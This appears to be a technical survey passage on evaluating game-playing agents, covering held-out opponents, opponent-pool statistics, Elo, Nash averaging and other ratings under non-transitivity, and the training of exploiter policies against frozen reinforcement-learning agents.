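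Eight of the 23 final teams beat the strongest published baseline. The winning team wrote rules by hand for each game and improved them by watching where they failed. The top two teams did very well in some games and badly in others. Many high-scoring agents worked well with one another but not with the background players, and in one video two of them eliminate the only background player and share its territory.

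Trivedi and colleagues blame overfitting and say that the final scenarios may have resembled the public ones more than they had expected. The final scores were also less independent because teams had already received feedback on almost a quarter of the final scenarios, and because choosing the best of three submissions on the final test favors lucky scores. Ranking one submission per team on the 39 scenarios not used for feedback would have been a cleaner test of play with unfamiliar players.

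### Seen and unseen opponents in capture the flag

A test can also include familiar opponents, so that the evaluator can compare an agent's results against familiar and unfamiliar ones. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Static Evaluation* for strategies in a simulated maritime game of capture the flag, with three players on each side. Their players were evolved programs. A language model repeatedly rewrote the code, and match results determined which versions it rewrote next. The researchers had first tried reinforcement learning, but the learned policies failed to beat handwritten strategies.

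The FAMOU paper compares its own system for evolving programs, FAMOU, with two others, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve. FAMOU adds its best programs to the opponents during evolution and gives more weight to the most difficult opponent. Each system ran three times with each of two language models. The final programs played 20 games against each of ten opponents. Five of these opponents had been used during evolution: the game's built-in hard bot and four handwritten strategies. The other five were handwritten strategies that had not been used during evolution.

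| System | Language model | Win rate, seen | Win rate, unseen | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.743 | 0.617 | 0.126 |
| ShinkaEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.780 | 0.342 | 0.438 |
| OpenEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.688 | 0.312 | 0.376 |
| FAMOU | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.776 | 0.530 | 0.246 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.523 | 0.335 | 0.188 |
| OpenEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.452 | 0.262 | 0.190 |

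The seen win rates for OpenEvolve with DeepSeek, FAMOU with Gemini, and ShinkaEvolve with Gemini come from arithmetic on the published averages.

Every system did worse against the unseen opponents, perhaps partly because these opponents were stronger. But their strength can't easily explain why ShinkaEvolve's score with DeepSeek fell from 0.780 to 0.342. FAMOU played the same ten opponents and did slightly worse than ShinkaEvolve against the familiar five, but much better against the new ones. ShinkaEvolve's programs had probably overfitted to the opponents they evolved against.

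FAMOU's advantage is less clear with Gemini. It still won the most games against unseen opponents, but its win rate dropped by more than ShinkaEvolve's. FAMOU also used more computation, because the comparison gave each system the same number of iterations rather than the same computing budget. An evaluator should report the win rates against both training and unseen opponents as well as the drop, because a player that wins few games in training can't drop by much.

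### How many opponents and how many games

Playing more games against the same few opponents reduces the luck in each result, but it doesn't tell the evaluator how the agent would do against others. Suppose an agent's average win rate is $p$, and its win rates against different opponents have a standard deviation of $s$. If the evaluator draws $n$ opponents at random and plays $m$ games against each, with no draws, the standard error of the measured average is

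$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{n} + \frac{p(1-p)-s^2}{nm}}.$$

If an agent's mean win rate across opponents is $p = 0.5$, with a standard deviation of $s = 0.25$ between opponents, then playing 20 games against each of five opponents estimates the mean with a standard error of about 0.12. Playing ten times as many games against the same five opponents reduces the standard error only to 0.11. Spreading the original 100 games over 20 opponents, with five games against each, reduces it to 0.07.

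A few games per opponent are not enough to identify which opponents are hard for the agent. In early tests, Li and colleagues found that rankings based on three games per opponent had almost no relation to rankings based on 20 to 40. An evaluator can start with a few games against many opponents, then play a new, longer set against those that did best.

Evaluators also need a large pool of opponents to find rare styles that defeat the agent. If one opponent in ten plays such a style, the evaluator needs 29 randomly chosen opponents for a 95 percent chance of including at least one who does.

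### Making the opponents different

A pool needs opponents of different strengths as well as styles, because doing well against strong players doesn't guarantee doing well against weak ones, or the reverse. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) uses a pool with both kinds of variety. It contains 43 programs from competitions held around 2000, most of them written independently. Some always play rock or follow the digits of pi, while others try to predict the opponent's next move.

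Each match lasts 1,000 rounds, so an agent can score between −1,000 and 1,000. The best program in the pool averaged 288. Reinforcement-learning agents that had trained only with another learner of the same type averaged 18 at most. One agent that remembered only the previous round averaged −531 and lost almost every round to its toughest opponent. Another, which remembered ten rounds, was hard to beat but couldn't take advantage of weak play. It averaged about zero and lost by only about 9 to its toughest opponent, much like a player choosing at random.

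The evaluator can also check how much the held-out opponents differ in style from the training opponents. In the same project, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the moves of 30 programs. Its predictions were right 69.1 percent of the time in games between those programs, and 55.7 percent in games between the 13 it had not trained on. A random guess would be right a third of the time. An evaluator could train a similar network on the agent's training opponents and test it on the held-out ones. If its accuracy barely falls, the two groups may play similarly.

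### Keeping the opponents out of model selection

Held-out opponents lose much of their value as a test if developers use them to choose the agent. Suppose a developer plays 20 equally good checkpoints against the held-out opponents and keeps the one with the best win rate. If luck gives each measured win rate a standard deviation of five percentage points, the chosen checkpoint's measured win rate will be, on average, about nine points above its true win rate. Repeated adjustments can also fit the agent to these opponents' habits, even if the agent never trains against them.

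The evaluator can split the opponents into two pools. Developers may use one to compare checkpoints and adjust training, but they don't see results from the other until they have chosen a final agent. Related opponents should go in the same pool, because if two versions of the same program were in different pools, developers would in effect be tuning against part of the final test. Li and colleagues recorded results against the unseen opponents throughout evolution, but reported the programs from the final iteration instead of picking the checkpoint that did best against those opponents.

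### When the opponents share the agent's habits

An opponent can be new to the agent and still play much like its training opponents. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) distinguishes cross-play within one training method from cross-play between methods. For three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that agents trained with a method called Other-Play scored 23.98 with copies of themselves, 17.36 with agents from other runs of the same method, and 12.18 with an outside player called Clone Bot. The drop in cross-play within the method was 6.62 points, a little over half of the 11.80-point drop with Clone Bot.

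Smaller changes to the code may make no difference. Wolski and colleagues tested this in Yokai, another cooperative game, using 11 versions of Other-Play that differed in details such as the type of network and the learning-rate schedule. Policies from the same version averaged 4.89 (± about 0.28) in cross-play, compared with 4.85 for policies from different versions. The experiment could have missed a small difference, and it covered only one game and one training method. Still, changing a few settings is probably a poor substitute for using opponents trained by another method.

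The same problem can arise when all the opponents learn from the same reward. An evaluator could train a hundred new blockers for the humanoid running game on the original reward, which favors staying upright, and still have none that play from the ground like the exploiter. To cover such behavior, the pool needs blockers trained on other rewards or programmed to stay on the ground.

Even a varied pool of opponents is no substitute for opponents trained to beat a particular agent. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues trained learning algorithms separately against each of the 43 rock-paper-scissors programs in their pool. On average, the most damaging opponent in the pool won only about 75 percent as much against a program as the best newly trained opponent did.

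## Ranking agents when no agent beats all the others

Testing agents against many opponents produces a table of win rates, one for each pair of players. People usually want a ranking instead. But if the results are non-transitive, no ranking can agree with all of them, and the top agent may rank first because of which agents were included.

### Elo ratings

Most rankings of game-playing agents use Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player $i$ has a single number $r_i$, and the predicted chance that $i$ beats $j$ depends only on the difference between their ratings:

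$$\hat{p}_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}.$$

A player with a 200-point lead should win 76 percent of games, and one with a 400-point lead 91 percent. After each game, player $i$'s rating changes by $K(S - \hat{p}_{ij})$, where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets the size of the step. If $K = 32$, a player 200 points ahead gains about 8 points by winning and loses about 24 by losing. The ratings settle when every player's average predicted result matches its average actual result.

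One number per player is enough only if strength adds up in a particular way. Suppose A beats B in 60 percent of games, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and B beats C in 70 percent, which is odds of 2.33 to 1. Elo multiplies the odds, so A should beat C at 3.5 to 1, or 78 percent of the time. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, show that Elo ratings can reproduce a whole table of win rates only if every group of three players satisfies

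$$\log\frac{p_{AB}}{p_{BA}} + \log\frac{p_{BC}}{p_{CB}} + \log\frac{p_{CA}}{p_{AC}} = 0,$$

where $p_{AB}$ is the chance that A beats B.

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, prove that Elo can't recover the right order even in some simple transitive games, which have no cycles. For example, suppose A beats both B and C in 51 percent of games, while B beats C in 99 percent. A should rank first because it beats each of the others more often than it loses to them, but Elo puts B first because B's average win rate is 74 percent and A's is 51.

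*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) reports that Elo predicts the outcomes of individual pairings well when each pair has played few games, but that it may not give a consistent ranking of the whole field, even if the results are transitive.

### A cycle, and some copies

Now suppose A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 70 percent, as before, but C beats A 65 percent. If each plays the others equally often, B wins 55 percent of its games, and A and C each win 47.5 percent. Elo therefore gives A and C the same rating and puts B about 35 points above them.

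| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 45% |
| B against C | 70% | 55% |
| C against A | 65% | 50% |

Elo rates B above A, although A usually beats B, and it rates C and A equally. B has the highest rating only because its win over C is the most lopsided result in the table.

The lead also depends on how many similar agents take part. The next table shows the average win rates after three exact copies of one agent join the tournament. Copies win half their games against each other.

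| Entrants | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 47.5% | 55% | 47.5% |
| Three extra copies of C | 40% | 64% | 49% |
| Three extra copies of A | 49% | 46% | 58% |
| Three extra copies of B | 55% | 52% | 37% |

Any of the three agents can come first, even though no agent has changed. Elo ratings rank agents in the same order as these averages when every agent plays every other agent equally often.

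Near-copies are common because one training run can save hundreds of checkpoints that play similarly. A tournament among those checkpoints favors whichever agent beats their shared style. The same bias can enter training, because some population methods, including the one behind the 2019 soccer teams, use Elo to decide which agents to replace.

Cycles also occur among strong programs. Balduzzi and colleagues found one in published results for the Go program Zen and several versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo. A version that relied on its value network, which estimates who is winning, won 70 percent of its games against a version that relied on its policy network. The policy version won every game against Zen, yet Zen won 60 percent of its games against the value version. Elo ratings fitted to eight programs predicted the wrong favorite in two of these three pairings.

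### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging so that copies would not affect the result. It works in four steps:

1. Turn the table of win rates into payoffs that are positive for the favorite, negative for the other player, and zero for an even match.
2. Imagine a game in which two people each secretly choose an agent to play for them. Each may also choose at random, with any probabilities they like, and each receives their agent's payoff.
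3. Find the Nash equilibrium of this game. It is a mixture of agents that no agent in the table can beat on average.
4. Score each agent by its average payoff against the mixture.

In the example, let the payoff be the win rate minus one half. A then gets +0.10 against B, B gets +0.20 against C, and C gets +0.15 against A. If the mixture contains all three agents, each must average exactly zero against it. Writing $a$, $b$ and $c$ for their weights, this gives

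$$0.10\,b - 0.15\,c = 0, \qquad -0.10\,a + 0.20\,c = 0, \qquad a + b + c = 1.$$

The solution is $a = 4/9$, $b = 3/9$ and $c = 2/9$. All three agents score zero, so Nash averaging ranks them equally. In a three-way cycle, each agent's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. A's weight is largest because B beats C by the largest margin, not because A is better.

The original method uses log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, as the payoff instead of the win rate minus one half. For results that fit Elo, log-odds are differences between ratings. Using log-odds here changes the weights only slightly, to 45, 33 and 22 percent. The choice matters more for lopsided results, because a rise from 90 to 99 percent in log-odds counts for slightly more than a rise from 50 to 90. A win rate of 100 percent has infinite log-odds, so the evaluator has to cap it.

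Suppose three copies of C join. They get the same payoffs as C against everyone, so the two people in the imaginary game gain no new options. C and its copies can share C's old weight, at 1/18 each, so the mixture plays exactly as before and every agent still scores zero. Other splits would work equally well, so Balduzzi and colleagues choose the most even equilibrium, the one with maximum entropy, and prove that it is unique.

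### The price of ignoring copies

Nash averaging measures an agent only against the mixture, which may contain very few agents. In the transitive example above, A beats everyone, so the mixture is A alone. B and C each win 49 percent of their games against A, so they get the same score, even though B beats C 99 percent of the time. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) raises a similar concern that, when a test has many tasks, Nash averaging may score agents on only a few of them despite plentiful data.

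Small changes in the results can also make the scores jump. If C beat A in only 51 percent of games in the earlier example, there would still be a cycle, so all three agents would score zero. If C's win rate fell to 49 percent, A would beat everyone and take all the weight, and B's score would drop to −0.10 even though B's own results had not changed. Even after 2,500 games between C and A, the standard error of C's win rate would be one percentage point, so luck alone could easily move B from a tie for first place to last.

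An evaluator can check for this problem by resampling the games at random and recalculating the ranking each time. *Game Arena* (2026) drew 1,000 such samples from 31,472 games of Werewolf, a hidden-role game, between language models. It found no cycles among the models, and Elo, the game-theoretic rating and two voting methods all ranked them in the same order.

The two voting methods would rank the agents in the cycle above differently. Copeland's method gives an agent one point for each opponent it beats and half a point for each tie, so A, B and C would tie with one point each. Ranked Pairs accepts results in order from most to least lopsided, skipping any that would complete a cycle. It would accept B's win over C and C's win over A, skip A's win over B, and rank B first. Copeland's method is also sensitive to copies, since adding three copies of C would put B in the lead with four points.

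Balduzzi and colleagues recognize that Nash averaging isn't always the right tool. It doesn't let evaluators choose how much each opponent counts, and they may have good reasons to care about some opponents more than others. For example, a developer whose agent will mostly face beginners should give beginners extra weight.

### Three soccer teams in a cycle

In 2019, Liu and colleagues used Nash averaging to choose test opponents for their two-against-two soccer agents. They had no human players or handwritten bots to compare with, so they started with ten teams from various earlier training schemes, each trained for 25 billion frames. They ran one million matches among these teams, and Nash averaging gave weight to only three of the ten.

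The paper calls the three teams A, B and C. A won or drew 59.7 percent of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1 percent against C, and C won or drew 65.3 percent against A. These figures include draws, so they don't establish a cycle alone. For instance, if 30 percent of the matches between A and B were draws, B would have won 40.3 percent and A only 29.7 percent.

The paper's matrix of expected goal differences is the better evidence for the cycle. Each match ended at the first goal, or after 45 seconds without one, so the expected goal difference is the share of wins minus the share of losses. All three teams also received weight in the equilibrium, which points to a cycle because three agents can share an equilibrium only if they form a cycle or are exactly even with one another.

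Elo ratings would not have shown this. They ranked B first with 1,084 points and C second with 1,069. A came fifth with 1,016, behind two teams that received no weight. Liu and colleagues say that Elo would have predicted a 62 percent win rate for B against A, although the standard formula gives about 60 percent for these ratings. B won only 40.3 percent of the actual matches.

They then used the three teams to test newly trained agents, averaging the goal differences using the equilibrium weights. They also ran a tournament of 50,000 matches among the best teams from the new populations, but the agent with the highest Elo rating in that tournament had a more mixed record against the three outside teams.

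Similarly, giving the policy a memory of earlier moments in the match helped slightly in the tournament but seemed to hurt against the outside teams. Liu and colleagues suggest that a policy with memory might overfit to the behavior of its own population. This would be the kind of brittleness that held-out opponents reveal, but the evidence is thin because there were only three outside teams and they proposed the explanation after seeing the results.

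They conclude that the training population was less diverse than the test set and that there is a "practical need for robustness to opponents", which they leave to future work. Their Nash average can show how a new agent does against three styles of play, but it wasn't designed to find the opponent the agent would do worst against.

### Ratings that allow cycles

Other methods try to predict who will win each pairing instead of declaring a tie. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a multidimensional version of Elo. In its simplest form, it gives each player two extra numbers, $x_i$ and $y_i$, and adds $x_i y_j - y_i x_j$ to the difference between the players' ratings before predicting a result. This term changes sign when the players swap places, and it can favor A over B, B over C and C over A at the same time. For the three Go programs, the method predicted the correct favorite in every pairing.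 But *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* points out that these ratings can still be manipulated by adding copies of agents.

*Online Learning of Counter Categories and Ratings in PvP Games* (2025) presents a simpler method, Elo-RCC, which learns to sort players into categories and corrects the Elo prediction according to which categories tend to beat which. Elo-RCC predicted results about as well as an earlier neural-network method and, unlike that method, can update after every match. An evaluator could use such a model to choose which pairings to test next, since opponents from a category that counters the agent's style are more likely to beat it.

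Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends it to any number of players and to games where players' interests partly coincide. Such games may have many Nash equilibria with different payoffs, and finding them can be impractical. Deviation ratings use a broader kind of equilibrium, in which the players' choices may be correlated. The method selects the equilibrium where switching to another agent lowers a player's payoff the most, and an agent's rating is the average change in payoff from switching to it. Adding copies of an agent doesn't affect the ratings, and for two-player zero-sum games the ratings match those from Nash averaging apart from a constant.

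Marris and colleagues tested deviation ratings on a version of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose if they choose the same move. When most players in the population favored paper, a plain average ranked scissors first, and with other populations it could rank rock or paper first. The deviation ratings stayed tied as long as the population still contained the full cycle. Once every player chose scissors less than half the time, the cycle disappeared and paper became the stronger move.

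Another method, α-Rank, models a population in which better strategies gradually replace worse ones, and rates each strategy by how common it is in the long run. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) uses it because Elo can't represent cycles. The result depends on a parameter, α, that sets how strongly the process favors better strategies. In one of the paper's games, a large α put all the weight on one combination of strategies, while smaller values spread it over several. Evaluators using α-Rank should therefore report results for more than one value of α.

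### Do cycles disappear among strong players?

A high rating is more reassuring if cycles occur only among mediocre players. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue that games people enjoy roughly fit this pattern. They picture the possible strategies as a spinning top, with skill as height and the amount of cycling as width. A few strategies at the bottom lose to nearly all the others. In the middle, many styles beat one another in cycles. Near the tip, style matters less and the more skilled player usually wins.

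"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that the middle of the top, where strategies of moderate skill beat one another in cycles, is very wide. If each player can send the other $n$ bits through its moves while both can still win or lose, then for any pattern of wins, draws and losses among $2^n$ strategies (rounded down), the game contains strategies that produce it. Each strategy first uses its moves to identify itself, and then both players look up the assigned result and play to produce it. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000, so it contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. These strategies play poorly because they lose on purpose whenever they are assigned a loss, so the proof does not show how much cycling there is at the tip, among the strongest strategies.

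The evidence for the narrow tip comes from experiments. For each of several games, the researchers built about 1,000 players from standard search programs, varying the search depth and random seed and including some players that tried to lose. They found the Nash equilibrium of the table of match results, removed the players in it as the first cluster, and repeated this with the remaining players. A large cluster means that many styles balance one another. In all the real-world games, the clusters were largest at middling skill and shrank toward the top, although the strongest players of Go on a three-by-three board still formed clusters of more than one style.

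Human games show a similar pattern. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) analyzed one billion games and found the most cycling at ratings of about 1300 to 1700, where most players are. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in human games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess).

The exploiter results don't fit this picture easily. In the humanoid running game, a runner that could not see its opponent did worse than the normal runner against ordinary blockers, but far better against the exploiter. Gleave and colleagues conclude that games which seem transitive can contain highly non-transitive relationships. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an exploiter trained against KataGo, a leading Go program. It won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, without playing Go well. The exploiter presumably loses to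 ordinary players whom KataGo would easily beat, so the exploiter, KataGo and those players would form a cycle.

If height in the spinning top means low exploitability, it's fair to say that KataGo isn't near the tip. An agent with an exploitability of 0.02 can't lose to anyone by more than 0.02 on average, so any cycle among such agents must consist of nearly even matchups. But a rating doesn't measure exploitability. KataGo's results against humans and other programs placed it far above them, and only a targeted search exposed its weakness.

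Unlike exploiters, the sampled players and the human players had also not trained specifically to beat one of the others at the top. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that a learning algorithm may find weak, highly exploitable strategies that happen to beat its current opponents, and that cycles may therefore affect learning algorithms more than people. Their experiments support the narrower claim that cycles shrink with skill among players not trained as exploiters. A high rating is therefore not a good reason to skip searching for an exploiter of a learned agent.

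### What a ranking cannot include

Every ranking here covers only the agents in the table. In the three-agent cycle, removing C makes A the best agent, removing A makes B the best, and removing B makes C the best. Adding copies of an agent doesn't change the ranking under Nash averaging, but leaving out a style of play can. None of the agents in the table can beat the Nash equilibrium, but its exploitability depends on every policy the game allows, including those not in the table.

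Adding an exploiter to the table may not help either. Suppose a fourth agent, D, beats A in 90 percent of games but wins only 5 percent against B and C. Against the old mixture, D's average payoff is

$$\tfrac{4}{9}(0.40) - \tfrac{5}{9}(0.45) \approx -0.07.$$

D can't beat the mixture, so it gets no weight, and A still scores zero and shares first place. Plain averaging would at least lower A from 47.5 to 35 percent, but it wouldn't show that one opponent caused the drop. The evaluator should therefore publish the full table and give each agent's worst result beside its rating. A's worst result is a 10 percent win rate against D, which almost every other agent beats.

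## Training a new opponent to beat the agent

A held-out opponent exposes a weakness only if it happens to play in a way the agent can't handle, whereas an exploiter learns to play that way. Gleave and colleagues trained the goalkeeper that lies on the ground in five steps:

1. Freeze the agent.
2. Make the frozen agent part of the environment. At each step, a short program asks the agent for its action, combines it with the exploiter's action and runs the game forward.
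3. Train the exploiter on results alone, with a positive reward at the end of the game if it wins and a negative one if it loses or draws.
4. Repeat the training with several random seeds, because one run may find a weakness that another misses.
5. Choose the best exploiter, play it against the agent in a large number of games, and compare its win rate with those of ordinary opponents.

The last step should use newly played games, because the results used to pick the best of several exploiters or checkpoints tend to overstate its strength.

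Step 3 leaves out the standing rewards used to train the original blockers and goalkeepers, so training rewards an exploiter for standing only when standing helps it win.

### The game from the exploiter's side

Just as a fixed opponent is effectively part of the agent's environment, the frozen agent is part of the exploiter's. Let $p(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the frozen agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $b$ be the exploiter's action. The transition rule for the exploiter is then

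$$T_p(s_{next} \mid s, b) = \sum_a p(a \mid s)\, T(s_{next} \mid s, a, b).$$

For continuous joint commands, an integral replaces the sum. If $R$ is the exploiter's reward in the original two-player game, its reward in the new game is

$$R_p(s, b, s_{next}) = R(s, a, b, s_{next}), \quad \text{with } a \text{ drawn from } p(\cdot \mid s).$$

The exploiter looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

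$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t R_p(s_t, b_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where the discount $\gamma$, which was 0.99 in the experiment, makes an early win worth more than a late one.

This is now an ordinary single-player problem, so any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm applies. The exploiter has to learn by playing, because $T_p$ is unknown even if the physics is known exactly. Gleave and colleagues let it play unlimited games against the agent but did not give it the agent's network weights.

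If the agent has a memory, as the shootout strikers do, its next action depends on that memory as well as on the positions of the bodies and the ball. For the reduction to work, the state $s$ has to include the memory, and the program has to clear it before each new game.

### What a win proves and what a failure leaves open

An exploiter's result, like any opponent's, gives a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, but calculating that bound requires the value of the game, $v^*$. Nobody knows this value for the game between the runner and the blocker, where the two players have different roles.

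The evaluator can still get a bound for the runner and its ordinary blocker together. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. The runner won 53 percent of games against the ordinary blocker and 14 percent against the exploiter. Its exploitability is therefore at least $v^* - 0.14$. The ordinary blocker's exploitability is at least $0.53 - v^*$, because the best possible runner would beat it at least as often as this one does. Adding the two removes the unknown value:

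$$(v^* - 0.14) + (0.53 - v^*) = 0.39.$$

The sum would be zero in a Nash equilibrium, so these two players were not in one. The sum doesn't determine how much of the 0.39 is the runner's exploitability. If $v^*$ were 0.30, the runner's exploitability would be at least 0.16 and the blocker's at least 0.23.

An exploiter's failure to beat the agent is only weak evidence that the agent has no weakness. Suppose an agent blunders only after one particular sequence of five moves, and the exploiter has ten options for each move. An exploiter that starts by moving at random will find the sequence about once in 100,000 games, and if it is rewarded only for winning, it can't tell when it is getting close. The exploiter may also settle on a mediocre strategy because every small change makes that strategy worse.

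We can sometimes tell that the search for a best response has failed. A best response wins at least as much against the agent as any other opponent does, so if an exploiter does worse than an ordinary opponent, the search missed a better strategy. This happened several times in the original experiment.

### The original experiment

Gleave and colleagues attacked 11 agents that Bansal and colleagues had trained and released. The agents came from four games in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: one runner from You Shall Not Pass, three strikers from the shootout Kick and Defend, three humanoid wrestlers from Sumo Humans, and four ants from Sumo Ants. Each agent had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps.

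Gleave and colleagues used PPO to train five exploiters against each agent, kept the best one, and reported results over 1,000 games for each pairing. Each exploiter trained for 20 million steps, between 1.5 and 2.9 percent of the number used to train the agent it faced. This took about eight hours on four processor cores.

The table ranks the results for the runner, and for the middle agent in two of the other games, by how much the exploiter gained over ordinary opponents. The figures for the ordinary goalkeeper and wrestler, and for the exploiter in the shootout, come from Gleave and colleagues' talk slides.

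| Agent under attack | Ordinary opponent wins | Exploiter wins |
|---|---|---|
| Runner | 47% | 86% |
| Striker | 80% | 93% |
| Humanoid wrestler | 71% | 62% |

The runner is the clearest case of brittleness. It won slightly more than half its games against a blocker trained to stop it, but 14 percent against one that never stood up. With 1,000 games, chance would shift the result by only about two points either way.

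The exploiter had a smaller effect in the shootout than the videos suggest. The striker already lost 80 percent of its games to an ordinary goalkeeper, and the exploiter raised that to 93 percent. Still, the striker's win rate fell by about two thirds, from 20 percent to 7.

In Sumo Humans, a player that falls over loses, so the exploiter could not lie down and instead learned to kneel stably in the middle of the ring. It won 88 percent of its games against the first wrestler, which kept falling over as it tried to tackle the kneeling player. It won 62 and 45 percent of its games against the other two, less than ordinary wrestlers did.

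Both wrestlers in a sumo match have the same task, so the game's value is 0.5 for each if a draw counts as half a win. The first wrestler scored at most 0.12 against its exploiter, so its exploitability is at least 0.38. For the second wrestler, the exploiter gives a lower bound of only 0.12, while the ordinary opponent that won 71 percent of matches gives 0.21. An evaluator should use whichever opponent gives the higher bound, even if it wasn't trained as an exploiter.

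Some of the wrestlers' losses may come from a change of rule instead of the change of opponent. In the original game, a match was a draw if a player fell before its opponent had touched it. Gleave and colleagues counted this as a loss for the player that fell, so that an exploiter could win without contact. The wrestlers had therefore trained under a rule that punished an untouched fall less. The ordinary wrestlers' results are a useful check because the new rule applied to them too.

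In Sumo Ants, no exploiter won more than 12 percent of its games. Gleave and colleagues had predicted that an agent would be harder to attack if its opponent controlled fewer of the numbers the agent observes. An ant's joint positions supply 15 of these numbers, and a humanoid's supply 24. The result fits the prediction, but ants also stand on four legs and are harder to tip over, and comparing the two bodies doesn't show which difference explains the result. Ordinary ants won more often than the exploiters, so the low figure doesn't mean the ants are hard to beat.

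The slides list further limits. All the games came from one collection, all the agents had learned through self-play, and an exploiter could change what the agent observed simply by moving its own body.

### Repeating the attack

Bansal and colleagues released only one runner, so later attacks on it show how much the result depends on who runs the test. *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, an undated web article, describes a rerun of the experiment with newer software. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2023) also ran the 2019 method in *Imitating Opponent to Win* to compare it with their own.

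| Test of the runner | Ordinary blocker wins | Exploiter wins | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues | 47% | 86% | 39 points |
| *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning* | 51% | 70% | 19 points |
| Bui and colleagues | 38% | 56% | 18 points |

The weakness appeared in all three tests, but the gain in the second and third was only about half as large as in the first. Something besides the exploiter must have differed, because the ordinary blocker's results also vary. Gleave and colleagues and Bui and colleagues each played 1,000 games, and luck would rarely produce a nine-point gap between samples of that size.

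The shootout results vary even more. Assuming the goalkeeper won every game the striker didn't, the best ordinary goalkeeper in the rerun won about 42, 67 and 62 percent of games against the three strikers, while their exploiters won about 62, 67 and 82 percent. The exploiters did about 20 percentage points better against the first and third strikers and no better against the second. Bui and colleagues report 28 percent for the ordinary goalkeeper and 48 percent for an exploiter trained by the 2019 method. An evaluator who tested only the second striker, using only the rerun's exploiter, would have found no sign of brittleness.

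### Better ways to search

Later researchers tried to help the exploiter learn more from each game. A 2021 method by Wu and others, described in slides by Gleave and colleagues, adds a second term to the PPO objective. This term measures how the agent's observations and actions change when the exploiter changes its policy, so the exploiter learns from the agent's reactions as well as the final result.

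Bui and colleagues gave the exploiter a prediction of the agent's next action at every step, along with the usual observations. The prediction comes from a separate network, the imitator, which learns to copy the frozen agent from recorded games. Another network is trained to distinguish the imitator's actions from the agent's, and the imitator improves by producing actions that this network misclassifies as the agent's.

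In the enhanced version, the imitator also learns to favor actions that would hurt the exploiter. This was meant to compensate for having few recorded games early in training. Both versions build on a 2021 method by Guo and others, which trains the exploiter to maximize its own reward minus the agent's.

The table shows the percentage of games that each opponent won against the agents of Bansal and colleagues.

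| Game | Ordinary opponent | 2019 method | 2021 method (Guo) | Imitator | Enhanced imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28 | 48 | 80 | 85 | 89 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38 | 56 | 68 | 58 | 67 |
| Sumo Humans | 7 | 22 | 36 | 73 | 72 |
| Sumo Ants | 39 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In Sumo Humans, the exploiter won twice as often with the imitator as with the best earlier method. Anyone who relied on an earlier search would have badly underestimated how easy the wrestlers were to beat. In the shootout, the 2021 method had already produced most of the improvement, and against the runner the imitator didn't help at all.

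Bui and colleagues seem to have kept the original sumo rule, since they explain that a player could get a draw by dropping to the ground untouched. This may be one reason the 2019 method won only 22 percent of their humanoid matches. Another 39 percent were draws, which count as successes for the method in the sense that the agent failed to win them.

The ant results depend on how one counts draws. The enhanced exploiter won only 3 percent of its matches but drew 77 percent, whereas the ordinary ant won 39 percent and drew 17 percent. The exploiter lost less often, but if a draw counts as half a win, the ordinary ant scores higher, at 47.5 percent against 41.5. None of the four search methods found an opponent as good as the existing one.

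Bui and colleagues also tested the trained opponents without letting them see the agent. The ordinary blocker's win rate against the runner fell from 38 percent to 1 percent, while that of the exploiter trained with the 2019 method fell only from 56 percent to 48 percent. The ordinary blocker has to watch the runner to stop it, whereas the exploiter apparently wins mostly with a routine that works wherever the runner goes.

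Timbers and colleagues, whose work on approximate exploitability supplied the earlier chess example, gave their exploiter the ability to look ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, the planning method behind many strong Go programs. Before each move, the exploiter tries out possible continuations, using the frozen agent's own policy to choose the agent's replies. A neural network learns from the results and guides later searches. In a card game, the exploiter must also infer from the agent's play which hidden cards it is likely to hold.

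Look-ahead makes it easier to find a trap that takes several precise moves to set, like the five-move sequence above. Gleave and colleagues needed only normal games, but look-ahead needs a simulator that can return to any position and an agent that will respond in positions that never came up in a real match.

### Attacking strategies written in words

By 2026, researchers were using exploiters as a standard measure alongside tournament results. Ding's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), includes Elo results for agents trained for a two-player video game and a section on their non-exploitability.

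Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play*, applied the idea to strategies that language models write as text. The same model carried out every strategy, so differences in results came from the text. They used 13 games and negotiations, including tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a blind auction.

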